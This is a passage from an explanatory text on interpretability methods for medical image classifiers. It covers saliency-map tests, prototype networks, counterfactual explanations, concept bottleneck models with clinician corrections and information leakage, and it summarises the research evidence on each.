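A basic test of a saliency map is to damage the model and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing it had learned was left. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two popular methods that produce sharp images, did not change. Integrated gradients maps had their positive and negative values scrambled, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible, so a viewer could have missed the difference.

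In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. It memorised the training images but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted the parts of the image that a person would expect. If a map for "type 1" looks much the same when the network was trained on random diagnoses, it cannot show what separates type 1 from type 3. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still be a poor guide to what the model used.

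Deletion tests are stricter. The program removes regions of the image in the map's order of importance, and if the map is faithful, the model's confidence should fall quickly. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven explanation methods this way on a classifier for breast MRI. They removed regions in several ways, including painting them black and blocking them inside the network's computation (attention masking). The table gives the average area under the confidence curve for some of the methods, where lower is better.

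| Order of removal | Painted black | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When the test removed regions by painting them black, the maps did hardly better than a random order, probably because black patches were so unlike the training images that they disrupted the model's output wherever they were. When it used attention masking instead, the differences were clear. A developer who reports that a map "passed a faithfulness test" therefore has to say how the test removed the regions. A map's appearance was also a poor guide to how well the method did in the test. In the malignant example that Poolpol and colleagues show, Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than those of the other methods, although Grad-CAM was among the best in the test.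 The classifier was right in only 57% of cases, so the ranking may be different for a more accurate one.

Another approach compares saliency maps with radiologists' markings. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for this and found that the maps located disease less accurately than radiologists did. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used the same benchmark for two newer models. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked the most representative point. The convolutional network's results by finding ranged from 96.4% for an enlarged heart at the training hospital to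 5.3% for thickening of the lung lining at hospitals in Hanoi.

A miss in this comparison can mean either that the map is unfaithful or that it correctly shows the model using something other than the disease. Location tests therefore measure plausibility, and a model that relies on a shortcut should fail them.

Chapagai and colleagues went on to ask a question closer to the doctor's, which is whether a plausible map means that the prediction is more likely to be right. They trained both models on radiographs from one American hospital and examined 303,768 decisions per model there, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models reported were false positives. For each map, they calculated

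E = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

A heat map's score, E, is 1.5 when 90% of its heat falls inside a chest region that covers 60% of the image, and 1 when the heat is spread evenly. If plausible maps tended to accompany correct findings, E would be higher for true positives than for false positives. At the training hospital, E for the convolutional network's maps separated true from false positives with an AUC of 0.484, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.646 for the model's own confidence. Adding E to an error detector based on confidence raised its AUC by at most 0.011 at any hospital, even at the upper end of the margin of error.

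Adding E made the detector for the convolutional network worse in Hanoi. At the training hospital, maps with more heat inside the chest were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, but in Hanoi they were associated with fewer. The detector was still applying the relationship it had learned at the training hospital. Refitting it with labelled cases from the new hospitals helped somewhat with missed findings but not with false positives.

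A mathematical property of the convolutional network may explain part of this. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the whole map adds up to S₁ − b₁, the class score minus a constant, so the map is the class score spread over the image. A confident false positive has strong evidence behind it, and that evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. Similarly, a model that mistakes a type 3 tumour for type 1 will usually highlight the tumour. However, Chapagai and colleagues tested only one summary of each map, E, and no radiologists took part, so a reader might notice something in a map that E does not capture.

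*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports a more favourable result: a measure of how widely the heat spread across the Grad-CAM map did distinguish right from wrong predictions of cell type. Trust rose in 86.7% of the expert evaluations after the expert had seen the map, although higher trust is welcome only if the prediction is right. The researchers still describe Grad-CAM as an indicator of plausibility, because agreement with experts cannot prove that a map reflects how the network decided.

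### Shortcuts nobody has thought of

A doctor who already suspects that a model relies on the ruler can check whether the heat map highlights it. A shortcut that nobody suspects is harder to discover. To test this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues built models with known defects (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They used radiographs of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as defective if making the same change to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

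When the researchers knew what to look for, saliency maps could reveal the tag and the stripes, but they did less well with the blur. When the explained images did not contain the signal, as would be the case for an unsuspecting user, the maps could not reliably distinguish defective models from sound ones. The maps also highlighted the signal for models that did not rely on it. A highlighted ruler therefore does not prove that the model used it. A more direct test is to cover the ruler, or photograph the lesion again without it, and rerun the model.

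Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts did not detect them with any of the explanations. Only one method helped those who had been warned, and only when the shortcut was visible. It measured the influence of a concept that the user had to name in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post hoc methods may detect unknown shortcuts. The user study seems more relevant to a doctor with one patient and one heatmap, although it did not involve medical diagnosis.

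### Similar cases

Instead of a heatmap, the program can show the doctor past cases that the model treats as similar. A prototype is a stored training case, or part of one, that the model compares with a new case. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) built this comparison into the model itself. Their network learns several prototypes for each class, each corresponding to a patch of a real training image that the program can display.

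For a new slide, the network computes features z for every patch and measures the squared distance d² between these and the features of each prototype. It converts the smallest distance into a similarity score:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny number that keeps the similarity score finite when the match is perfect. Each tumour type's total score is a weighted sum of the similarity scores, S = Σ wⱼsⱼ. In the following example, all weights are 1 and each total includes only the scores for that type's two prototypes.

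| Prototype | d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, first | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Type 1, second | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Type 3, first | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Type 3, second | 4.0 | 0.2 |

Type 1 scores 3.5 and type 3 scores 0.9. If these are the only two types, softmax gives type 1 a probability of about 93%. The doctor can see that most of the total comes from one match and compare the two patches side by side.

In this design, the weighted sum produces the diagnosis, so no second method is needed to approximate the model's calculation afterwards. The design can also reveal errors that a heatmap would hide. The best-matching type 1 prototype may show ink, or it may show tissue that the doctor would call type 3, which suggests a wrong training label. It may also be that none of the type 3 prototypes resembles the form of type 3 the doctor is looking at, so the model had no suitable comparison. Researchers have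 also let experts remove or replace faulty prototypes.

The weak point is the distance d², because the network's features may not reflect what a pathologist means by similar. One of the pathology models described earlier in effect matched patches by laboratory. A doctor shown such a pair would see two pink patches of cells, with no indication that they were matched because of their stain. The pair alone doesn't show why the model matched the patches, much as a heatmap doesn't show what the model used in a region.

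A doctor's sense of similarity also depends on context. Ilievski and colleagues mention the linguist Labov's classic finding that people may call the same object a cup, a bowl or a vase depending on whether they imagine it with soup or flowers. A pathologist might likewise judge a tumour to be more like type 3 after learning that the patient is six years old. A prototype network that receives only the slide computes the same distance whatever the patient's age.

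There is little medical evidence on how much these displays help. Only three of the 387 ultrasound studies mainly used prototypes or concepts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested a related method that ranks training cases by their influence on a prediction. Participants who did not know about the shortcut failed to detect it with this ranking too.

### Why type 1 and not type 3

The doctor in this dispute probably does not need all the evidence for type 1, because much of it, such as crowded cells or a high rate of cell division, may also support type 3. An answer to "Why type 1 and not type 3?" leaves out whatever the two types share. If the answer includes a feature that the doctor interprets differently, that feature is where the doctor and the model disagree.

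A counterfactual explanation answers this question with an altered image. The program looks for a new image x′ that the model would call type 3 and that differs as little as possible from the original x. It does so by minimising

loss(f(x′), type 3) + λ × distance(x, x′)

The first term is large when the model's answer f(x′) is not type 3, the second grows as the image changes, and λ sets the balance between them. Minimising this over raw pixels usually produces faint noise that flips the prediction but means nothing to a doctor. Programs therefore often use a generative model trained on real slides to search only among realistic images. They change the image in small steps until the prediction flips, then show the two versions side by side. If the nuclei have become larger, the model apparently links nuclear size to type 3. If only the shade of pink has changed, the doctor has good reason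 to suspect that the stain is influencing the prediction.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used counterfactuals in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* to examine five programs that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They generated altered versions of skin images that received a different prediction, and dermatologists described what had changed. The programs relied partly on the pattern of pigment in the lesion, as dermatologists do, and partly on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A heatmap would hardly have revealed the reliance on colour balance, because colour balance affects the whole image.

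That audit looked for patterns across many images. A single counterfactual for one patient is weaker evidence, because other small changes might also have flipped the prediction. The generative model can also alter several features at once. If larger nuclei and darker stain went together in its training data, it may change both, and the doctor can't tell which one mattered. Even a perfect counterfactual describes only the diagnostic model's boundary between the two types, which may be in the wrong place.

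A near miss is a real case that closely resembles the patient's but belongs to the other type. For example, the program might show the doctor the most similar type 3 tumour in its records. Unlike a generated image, such a case can have a diagnosis confirmed by molecular tests. But two real tumours differ in many ways, and someone still has to work out which difference led the model to classify them differently.

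Finzel and colleagues try to describe the difference in words. To explain a trained image classifier, their program, CoReX, first identifies the patterns in the network's last convolutional layer that contributed most to a prediction and locates them in the image. It then records their relative positions, such as above, inside or to the right. Finally, a rule-learning program searches for rules that reproduce the classifier's answers. A person has to look at examples of each pattern and name it.

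For a classifier of teapots and vases, one rule was that an object is a teapot if its spout is to the right of its handle. This is odd because it holds only for teapots that face right, yet a heatmap highlighting the spout and handle would have looked sensible. When the classifier gets an image wrong, CoReX can list which parts of the rule the image fails to meet. In the tumour case, it might show that the model's rule for type 3 requires dead tissue surrounded by tightly packed cells, and that the model did not detect the dead tissue. The doctor could then point out the dead tissue on the slide.

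The rules matched the classifier's answers in 99.8% of test images of healthy and cancerous colon tissue. But a rule can match the answers without naming what the classifier used. To check this, Finzel and colleagues switched off the patterns named in the rules. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on artificial images of faces with correctly or wrongly placed features, but stayed at 0.94 on the colon tissue. The classifier evidently did not need the patterns in the colon tissue rules, so the medical example is much weaker evidence that the rules are faithful than the 99.8% match suggests.

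CoReX also lets a user forbid a rule. After Finzel and colleagues excluded a rule that relied on an artefact at the border of some face images, the program found other rules that covered all the previous examples except the outlier with the artefact. This changed only the explanation, so a doctor who corrects such a rule has not yet corrected the classifier.

In a small study, four bird experts ranked explanations for a classifier of similar species. They preferred heatmaps combined with verbal rules to either alone. They agreed with each other fairly well on the rankings for sparrows but poorly on those for blackbirds. They judged how useful the explanations seemed, and the study did not test whether they could spot the classifier's mistakes.

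### The dispute over post hoc explanations

Apart from prototype networks, these methods are post hoc, meaning they explain a prediction the model has already made. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept that post hoc explanations can help developers audit a model. But they doubt that a doctor can use them to decide whether to believe a prediction about an individual patient, and recommend thorough validation instead. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) is a reply to them and to other critics.

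One of the critics' premises is that post hoc explanations only approximate the model's reasoning. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model and so make the model unnecessary. Hatherley and colleagues answer that doctors' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, and that scientists learn from idealised models they know to be false. Rudin's argument also seems too strong. For the convolutional network described above, the full map behind Grad-CAM is an exact breakdown of the score by location, yet nobody could use it in place of the network. But that exactness did not help to identify wrong predictions, so defenders of these methods have to show more than that the premise is overstated.

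The comparison with doctors is only partly convincing. A pathologist who says "because of the nuclei" can answer a follow-up question, and colleagues can learn over the years when to believe that pathologist. Hatherley and colleagues themselves give an example of what goes wrong when a stated reason is not the real one, in which a manager cites a lack of money to reject a proposal but in fact fears losing influence. The lack of money may be a good reason, but more money would not change the decision. Similarly, a doctor who believes that the model relied on the nuclei, when it relied on the stain, will wrongly predict what it does with the next slide.

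Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also argue that a heatmap leaves the doctor to decide what the highlighted region means, and that people tend to assume the model used whatever they themselves would find important. Hatherley and colleagues reply that explanations can still give users a functional understanding, the ability to predict how the output will change when the input changes, and cite an experiment in which explanations improved this ability. A useful test of an explanation in the tumour dispute is therefore whether the doctor can now say what would have made the model answer "type 3". Counterfactuals provide this information directly, while a heatmap for type 1 mostly leaves the doctor to guess.

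A further premise is that explaining a prediction does not justify it. Even if the doctor knew exactly how the model produced "type 1", the tumour might still be type 3. Hatherley and colleagues largely accept this. They suggest combining post hoc explanations with information about how the developers built the model, what data they used, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. This is sensible, but most of the justification then comes from the added information. Learning that the model was trained on only a handful of type 3 tumours would give the doctor a good reason to distrust "type 1", with or without a heatmap.

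The critics' last premise is that explanations may be unsafe because they make doctors more willing to follow wrong advice. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations carry the same risk, and cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which heatmaps made radiologists more accurate. Settling this point will require experiments with doctors, because tests on the heatmaps alone cannot show how people use them. Validation, the alternative that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam prefer, also has limits. It can miss a shortcut, and a model that is right for 95% of patients may still be wrong about a particular patient.

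## Models whose intermediate findings an expert can correct

A heatmap can show the doctor where the model found its evidence for type 1, but it doesn't name that evidence or let the doctor change it. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named findings from the image and then derives the diagnosis from those findings alone. The doctor can replace a finding they think is wrong, and the program recomputes the diagnosis. Researchers call this an intervention. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older two-step approach and showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into such a model, provided the training cases are labeled with both the findings and the diagnosis.

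### From findings to a diagnosis

The model has two parts. A deep network, g, turns the image x into findings c = g(x), each a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A second function, f, usually much simpler, turns the findings into a diagnosis, y = f(c). The image affects the diagnosis only through the findings, because they are f's only input.

Suppose a tumour model has two findings, round nuclei (c₁) and dead tissue (c₂), and calculates

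log-odds of type 1 over type 3 = 3c₁ − 2c₂ − 1

For the disputed slide, it predicts c₁ = 0.9 and c₂ = 0.2. The log-odds are 1.3, which gives type 1 a probability of 0.79. The doctor sees no round nuclei on the slide and sets c₁ to 0. The log-odds fall to −1.4 and the probability to 0.20, so the model now favours type 3 too. Other entries would have pointed to a different source of the dispute:

| What the doctor enters | Probability of type 1 | Where the two differ |
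|---|---|---|
| No round nuclei | 0.20 | What the nuclei look like |
| Dead tissue present | 0.43 | The dead tissue, and perhaps how much it should count |
| Round nuclei, no dead tissue | 0.88 | The weights, or something not on the list |

In the first row, the doctor can leave the rest of the slide aside, and a colleague or a special stain could settle the question about the nuclei. In the last row, the doctor accepts all the model's findings but still believes the tumour is type 3. The doctor may be relying on something this model doesn't use, such as the patient's age.

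The program can also search for the decisive finding. Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Explanation* with ovarian ultrasound images from the Mayo Clinic and with chest radiographs. Their search ranks the findings by how strongly they affect the score for the diagnosis. It then tries every combination of "absent" and "present" for the top finding, the top two, and so on, until the diagnosis changes. In the tumour example, it would stop at the round nuclei and never report that dead tissue alone would also have shifted the diagnosis towards type 3. A doctor who doubts a particular finding should therefore test it directly.

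### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training these models. In independent training, g learns to predict the findings, while f learns the diagnosis from the true findings in the training data. In sequential training, f learns from g's predictions instead, so it can adapt to g's typical mistakes. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

Σ [L(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)]

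The outer sum runs over the training cases, L is the penalty for an error, and λ sets how much the findings count compared with the diagnosis. If λ is close to zero, training barely ties the network to the named findings, and it becomes an ordinary classifier.

The main medical test used 36,369 knee radiographs. The models graded arthritis on a four-level scale from ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The root mean square error was 0.435 grades with independent training and 0.418 with the other two methods, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. It did reduce accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, where the ordinary network was wrong in 17.5% of cases, the joint model in 20% and the other two in 24%.

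Bottleneck models can also be less prone to shortcuts. When Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background in training and then swapped the backgrounds for testing, the ordinary network was wrong in 63% of cases and the bottleneck models in 48% to 50%. Many species share a finding such as a black wing, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training and the bottleneck models were less likely to associate it with any one of them. A bottleneck model can still learn a shortcut for the finding itself. If most slides with round nuclei come from one laboratory, g can learn to recognise that laboratory's stain and report it as round nuclei.

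### Corrections by simulated experts

In most intervention experiments, a program rather than a doctor corrects the findings. It enters the true values from the data set, as an expert who never makes a mistake would. Correcting two findings this way reduced the error on the knee radiographs from over 0.4 to about 0.3 grades. The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others without corrections but the best once all ten findings were corrected, because its f had been trained on true findings. A joint model with a very low λ became slightly worse after corrections, because its predicted findings no longer matched their names and its f had been trained on those predictions instead of the true values.

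Correcting the findings improved diagnosis by varying amounts in several medical models from 2026. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) describes a cancer imaging model trained with findings labelled in only 10% of cases. Replacing every wrong finding raised the AUC by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), correcting 18 findings raised a skin diagnosis model's accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, to 82.8%.

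Some of these models use vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can therefore score how well an image matches a phrase such as "irregular border". The system in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* scores skin findings this way and passes them to a language model, which names the diagnosis. *NeRD* (2026) lets the user correct findings within the model's written reasoning, after which the model generates a new diagnosis. Correcting 73 cases, with an average of 2.26 corrections per case, raised accuracy on the test set from 80.8% to 85.8%.

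The *NeRD* experiment corrected only diagnoses already known to be wrong, so it couldn't turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one. A doctor doesn't know in advance which diagnoses are wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) edited every image in a large set of everyday photographs, using the true labels. This corrected 41% of the wrong predictions but also changed 2.7% of the right ones. Since the model was initially right in 82% of cases, the edits gained about 7.5 correct answers per 100 images and lost about 2.2.

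Correcting a single finding may also do very little. In the bowel polyp classifier from *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment*, setting any one finding to zero changed the F1 score by less than one percentage point. The researchers compare this to how endoscopists combine many features. But such small effects would make a dispute harder to trace, because the doctor could correct one finding after another without seeing the diagnosis change.

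### Which finding to check first

Checking every finding takes time, so the order in which an expert checks them matters. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several rules for choosing that order, again with simulated experts. For bird photographs, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when the simulated expert started with the findings whose probability was closest to 0.5.

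Another rule asks about the finding whose correction is likely to change the diagnosis most. Its score for finding i is

sᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) × D₀ + cᵢ × D₁

Here cᵢ is the predicted probability that the finding is present, and D₀ and D₁ (Kullback-Leibler divergences) measure how far the diagnosis probabilities would move if the expert entered "absent" or "present". In the tumour example, round nuclei score 0.085 and dead tissue 0.070, so the program would select the nuclei first. The uncertainty rule would select dead tissue first, because its probability of 0.2 is closer to 0.5 than the 0.9 for round nuclei. That rule tends to leave confident mistakes until last, and the prediction of round nuclei in this dispute may be one.

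On skin images, the rule based on expected change worked best, though its advantage over a random order was smaller than on bird images. Correcting the findings with the largest errors first did very well on all the data sets, but it requires knowing the correct findings in advance. A doctor who disagrees with the model can approximate this order by starting with the finding that looks most wrong.

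### Corrections by clinicians

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* reports an experiment in which clinicians corrected a model's findings. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images showing either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model displayed 22 findings, each with a slider, and its own diagnosis was right for 70% of the images.

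Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders, making 93 changes. Only 14 of these changes altered the model's diagnosis. In about half of the changes, the clinicians moved a slider part of the way or changed the same finding repeatedly, probably to see how the model would react rather than just to correct the finding. The findings mostly became more accurate, but the model's diagnoses generally did not. Clinicians who used the sliders were right in 78.6% of cases, and those who didn't were right in 78.0%. The researchers suspect that the model did not weigh the findings as the clinicians did. With only 12 participants, the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

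Clinicians' diagnoses matched the model's original diagnosis on 65.6% of images when they used the sliders, compared with 81.8% when they did not. The researchers suggest that the sliders brought the clinicians' trust closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. A simpler explanation is that clinicians use the sliders mainly when they already disagree with the model.

This small study provides much weaker support than one might expect from the simulations. In the simulations, the program selected the findings and a simulated expert entered their true values, while the clinicians chose which findings to correct and could make mistakes.

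### Making one correction go further

In the basic model, correcting one finding leaves the others untouched, even if they usually occur together. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a bird whose main colour the user corrects to yellow. The model should then also consider a yellow crown more likely. Their version learns how the raw scores of the findings vary together, using a multivariate normal distribution. With two findings, if the expert's correction moves the score of the first from μ₁ to η₁, the expected score of the second becomes

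μ₂ + (Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁) × (η₁ − μ₁)

where Σ₂₁ is the covariance of the two scores and Σ₁₁ is the variance of the first. Suppose round nuclei and dead tissue rarely occur together, so that Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁ is −0.5. The predicted findings of 0.9 and 0.2 correspond to raw scores of 2.2 and −1.4. If the doctor's correction lowers the score for round nuclei by 3.8, the score for dead tissue rises by 1.9, to 0.5, and its probability from 0.2 to about 0.6. This makes type 3 even more likely, although the doctor has said nothing about dead tissue.

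Automatically updating other findings when a doctor corrects one saves work if the patient is typical. In an unusual case, an accurate correction can introduce an error into a finding the doctor hasn't checked, so the display should show which other findings have changed. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the method to unnamed variables, which carry information that the listed findings lack. These variables also change after a correction, but a doctor can't check them against the slide.

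Hospitals may already have a classifier that they don't want to retrain. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a way to let doctors intervene on such a network. A small model, called a probe, learns to predict the findings from the network's internal activations. When the doctor corrects a finding, the program looks for the smallest change to the activations that makes the probe predict the corrected value. The rest of the network then computes the diagnosis from the changed activations. The researchers also fine-tune the network so that it responds better to such changes. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reviews methods that turn one layer of a trained network into a bottleneck using only a small set of cases with labelled findings.

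Thapa and colleagues instead mapped the features of a trained network to those of BioMedCLIP, a medical vision-language model, and built the bottleneck on top. On the ultrasound images, this lowered accuracy from 89% to 85% on one test set and raised it from 73% to 74% on another. Specialists helped choose the 34 findings and reviewed predictions, but the researchers didn't measure whether clinicians diagnose better with the system. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) describes a method that stores corrections and reuses them for similar cases.

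### Findings missing from the list

If the doctor's diagnosis rests on a finding that the model doesn't have, the doctor has nothing to correct. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Measuring What Matters*, using pictures of fictional robots that models had to sort into two types by their body parts. The researchers made up the sorting rule, so they knew exactly which findings mattered. An ordinary network was right in 88% of cases. The table shows the accuracy of standard bottleneck models.

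| Findings in the model | No corrections | All corrected without mistakes | All corrected by an expert who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every finding that matters | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Only those visible in the training images | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| The same list, with labels from an AI model | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% |

The training images included only six of the ten foot shapes, so the bottleneck model with the incomplete list remained less accurate than the ordinary network even after perfect corrections. It was right for 92% of robots with a foot shape from the training images, but for only 77% of the others.

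A list of findings also leaves out where each finding is. *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (2025) criticises medical bottleneck models for using only findings about the image as a whole, and proposes findings that include location. A pathologist may accept that the slide contains dead tissue but object that it lies outside the tumour. In a standard model, the pathologist can enter this objection only by setting "dead tissue" to absent.

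Another way to handle an incomplete list of findings is to let more information through. *Concept Bottleneck Models* already considers a side channel that carries information directly from the image to the diagnosis. But correcting a finding may then not remove its influence on the diagnosis, because the side channel may carry the same finding. If the doctor removes "round nuclei" from the findings and the model still answers "type 1", it may still be using the round nuclei.

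*Concept Embedding Models* (2022) represents each finding with a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a single number. This leaves room for details that the finding's name doesn't cover. The training includes random corrections so that the model learns to respond to them, which slightly lowers its accuracy when no one corrects it. In the robot task, however, neither this design nor two other flexible ones beat the ordinary network when the list of findings was incomplete. The embeddings did contain the shape of the unfamiliar feet, which a separate test recovered with 99% accuracy. But the part of the model that chose the robot's type had been trained only on familiar feet and couldn't use the information.

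### Information that leaks past the findings

Even a model without a side channel can pass hidden information to f, which is called leakage. Suppose a jointly trained network reports round nuclei as 0.9 on slides from a laboratory that mostly sends type 1 tumours, and as 0.7 on other slides. The doctor reads both values as "present", but f can use the difference to distinguish the laboratories. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model stored the name of a basketball team in the finding "young" because the name helped to predict "male".

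*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In inter-concept leakage, the predicted value of one finding contains information about another that the true labels don't contain. In task leakage, the predicted value reveals more about the diagnosis than the true finding would:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

Here Ĉᵢ is the predicted finding, Cᵢ is the true finding, Y is the diagnosis, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

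Leakage can make a correct correction harmful. When the doctor replaces 0.9 with 0 or 1, this corrects the finding but also removes the hint about the laboratory, so a model that relied on the hint becomes less accurate. This explains why perfect corrections lowered accuracy so much in the last row of the robot table, which shows a version of the bottleneck designed for labels from an AI model. To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each model's findings with the same values rounded to 0 or 1. No finding changed from present to absent or the reverse, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models must have been using the exact values. The researchers saw the same drop on two real data sets.

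A developer can run this rounding test on a diagnostic model before any doctor uses it. Leakage often improves accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone won't reveal it. In another test, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, the developer trains one simple classifier on the true findings and another on the predicted findings. If the second classifier predicts the diagnosis better, the predicted findings contain extra information. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose a measure based on information theory, which they tested mainly on artificial data.

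The most direct remedy for leakage is a hard bottleneck, which passes only 0 or 1 to f for each finding. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat and discards the model's legitimate uncertainty about a finding. Concept embeddings instead pass more information to f, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that they tend to increase leakage.

### Expensive labels and mistaken corrections

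If a model uses 20 findings, someone has to label all 20 in every training case, as well as the diagnosis. The medical data sets that researchers use most are therefore small. One has 3,230 skin images with 48 findings, and another has 2,022 with seven. Koh and colleagues point out that labelled findings can reduce the number of cases a model needs. On the knee radiographs, a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data matched an ordinary network trained on all of it. Developers can also extract findings from existing reports, but Thapa and colleagues note that a report covers a whole examination and rarely links each finding to a particular image.

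Careless labelling does lasting damage. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly reversed some of the labels for findings in a set of bird photographs before training.

| Reversed labels | Accuracy after correcting every finding |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 10% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 53.1% |

The model trained with 40% of the labels reversed did worse after a perfect expert corrected every finding than the cleanly trained model did without help (74.3%). The wrong labels also distorted what f learned about the findings, and correcting an individual case can't repair that. Real labelling errors are less random than these and probably concentrate on the findings that experts find difficult.

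Doctors are most likely to enter wrong corrections on these same difficult findings. Park and colleagues also simulated such mistakes. Models trained on clean labels tolerated a few, while those trained on noisy labels deteriorated quickly. In the robot task with the complete list, an expert who was right about each finding 80% of the time raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6% by correcting at most one uncertain finding per robot. When the expert corrected all of them, accuracy was only 86.0%, because the extra corrections introduced more errors than they removed. Doctors should therefore correct only the findings they are sure about.

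It also matters which findings the expert gets wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the simulated expert with a language model that was also right about 80% of the findings. The simulated expert achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, while the language model achieved only 11%. Most of the language model's mistakes were about whether the robot had knees, which was also the finding the bottleneck model most often got wrong. A doctor who has trouble with the same findings as the model would be similarly poor at correcting it, even with good overall accuracy.

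After a mistaken correction, the model may appear to support the doctor. In the tumour example, the probability of type 1 falls to 0.20 because the doctor entered "no round nuclei", and it would fall even if that entry were wrong. The new answer follows from the doctor's own reading of the nuclei, so the doctor shouldn't count it as a second opinion in favour of type 3.

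## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

A heatmap or a similar case shown beside "type 1" may help the doctor see that the diagnosis is wrong, or may make the diagnosis more convincing. Researchers test this with reader studies, in which clinicians judge cases with different kinds of help from a model, and the researchers already know the correct diagnoses. Such studies are rare. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which only about 5% of evaluations of AI explanations had real users do their real tasks.

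### Comparing plain advice with explained advice

A useful experiment compares the model's advice alone with the same advice plus an explanation. Comparing explained advice with no AI at all would not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Some of the advice also has to be wrong, and the researchers have to report those cases separately, because average accuracy can rise while doctors catch fewer of the model's errors.

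In the earlier example of 100 cases, doctors who saw only the model's advice caught 12 of its 20 errors and got at most 84 cases right. Suppose a heatmap makes all the advice more convincing. The doctors reject only 2 of the 80 right answers instead of 8, but they catch only 8 errors. They get 86 cases right (78 plus 8), so the heatmap would look like a success in an experiment that measured only accuracy. Yet 12 patients now receive the model's wrong diagnosis, compared with 8 before.

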